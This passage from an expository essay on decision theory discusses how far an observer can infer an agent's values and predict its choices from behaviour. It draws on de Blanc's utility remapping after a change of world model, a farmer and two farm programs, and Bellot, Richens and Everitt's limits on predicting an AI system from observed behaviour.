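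| New place | Old place it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wants the right end of the corridor still wants it, as it should. For the other agent, the procedure makes the middle of the corridor half as good as the goal, a value nobody chose when writing the original function.

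De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. It is also limited because the maps depend only on how states behave and what they look like to the sensors. If the new model divided the right end into two places, one with a person asleep on the floor, both would probably map to the old right end and get a utility of 1. The old function did not distinguish them, and the procedure gives the agent no way to learn that it should.

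The observer of the farmer doesn't know what she valued before the traveller came, whereas De Blanc's designers know exactly what they wrote but still have to decide what it should mean in the new model. They are deciding what they want, and more evidence about the agent's behaviour would not settle that.

What they wrote can also matter more after a change of model than before. Suppose two programs manage farms, and each stores the probabilities of rain and drought and how much a bag of rice is worth in each case.

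| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Old probabilities (rain, drought) | 1/2, 1/2 | 4/7, 3/7 |
| Worth of rice (rain, drought) | 1, 1 | 6/7, 8/7 |
| Old ratio of weights | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probabilities after the upgrade (rain, drought, flood) | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Worth of rice in a flood | 1 | 1 |
| New weights (rain, drought, flood) | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |

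Both programs make the same choices until an engineer installs a new world model with its own probabilities. They then bet differently from each other on rain and drought, because the new probabilities replace the old ones while each program keeps its stored value for rice. A designer who had tested only the second program's behaviour would not have known to expect this.

### Predicting an artificial agent from its behaviour

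Many artificial agents learn from data and have no utility function that an engineer could read, so the observer is again limited to behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much the observer could then predict about what the agent will do in a new setting. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent acts as though it had a causal model of its environment, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility in that model. The model is also "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched the agent. The observer also sees how much utility each decision produced.

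In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. Two in five patients have blood pressure at a particular level. Of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. Of the other patients, a third do well on either treatment. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Two causal models match everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite choices.

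| Causal model | Patients who do well on A, with the second drug | Patients who do well on B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 20% | 80% |
| Another possible model | 80% | 40% |

They disagree about the three in five patients whose blood pressure would not otherwise have been at that level. Neither the observer nor the system has ever seen these patients at that level, so the data provide no evidence about how they would respond to it.

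The authors work out how much he can still infer. In the worst case for B, every one of the unseen patients would do badly on B and well on A. The advantage of B over A, as the system sees it, is therefore at least

*P*(level and does well, on B) + *P*(level and does badly, on A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

By the same reasoning, A's advantage is at least −0.8. The system might therefore rate B as much as 0.8 better than A or as much as 0.4 worse, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of patients had been at that level, with the same success rates, B's advantage would be at least 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A.

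Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. Whenever their condition fails, each decision is the best one under some model that fits the data. Watching an agent that is grounded in several settings narrows the range. An observer who knows that something about the patients has changed, but not how, cannot rule anything out, however much data he has. Beliefs about what would have happened can be just as hard to recover. One definition of fairness is that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, and Bellot and colleagues show that the system's behaviour cannot reveal whether it believes this.

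All of this assumes that the observer knows what the system values. But the system may have learned to value something related to the patient's recovery instead of the recovery itself. Suppose that whenever the patient does well by the observer's measure, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the patient also does well by the system's. The two figures in the example then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between the two measures, both figures fall to −1, the same as if he had never watched the system. He needs to assume some connection to learn anything, but he cannot check that assumption from behaviour, and the same is true of Savage's constant outcomes.

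These theorems raise a different problem from the farmer's case. Even if her observer knew what rice was worth to her in every season, he could not work out from her old bets how she would bet on floods. The theorems also assume a fixed list of variables, while an agent like de Blanc's may replace that list. Someone who observes a learning system through a major upgrade could therefore be uncertain about its values, its beliefs about unfamiliar cases and the variables it now uses to represent both.

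### What the discovery creates

Learning about floods could have caused the observer's difficulty by making the farmer's values depend on the state. It did change her values this way if she moved her fields. But rice may have been worth three times as much to her in a flood all along, and the traveller only made her think of it. Values can also depend on the state without any discovery, as the husband's do in Aumann's example.

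Her choices were already ambiguous before the discovery, since her equal bets on rain and drought would also have fitted probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7, as with the second program. Each new state adds one more unknown, here the worth of rice in a flood. The observer must now also work out what changed between the two sets of bets.

The most plausible complaint is that the discovery removes the convention that had settled the ambiguity. If the convention is that some outcome is worth the same in every state, the complaint is literally true when that outcome disappears from the model, as with the temperature of de Blanc's atoms. Rice did not disappear, so the observer can still treat its value as constant. Before the traveller came, he could also assume that the farmer changed her odds on rain and drought only when she had evidence about them. If "rain" still means what it did, he now has to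 give up one of these two assumptions to explain her new bets. If he keeps treating the value of rice as constant, he has to claim that hearing about floods made her think drought more likely than rain, and he might be wrong about that.

He could find out by asking her, before and after the traveller's visit, how many bags of rice in a rainy season would be as good to her as one bag in a drought. If she answered one bag each time, her beliefs must have changed. If her answer rose from one bag to one and a third, her odds on rain and drought have not changed.
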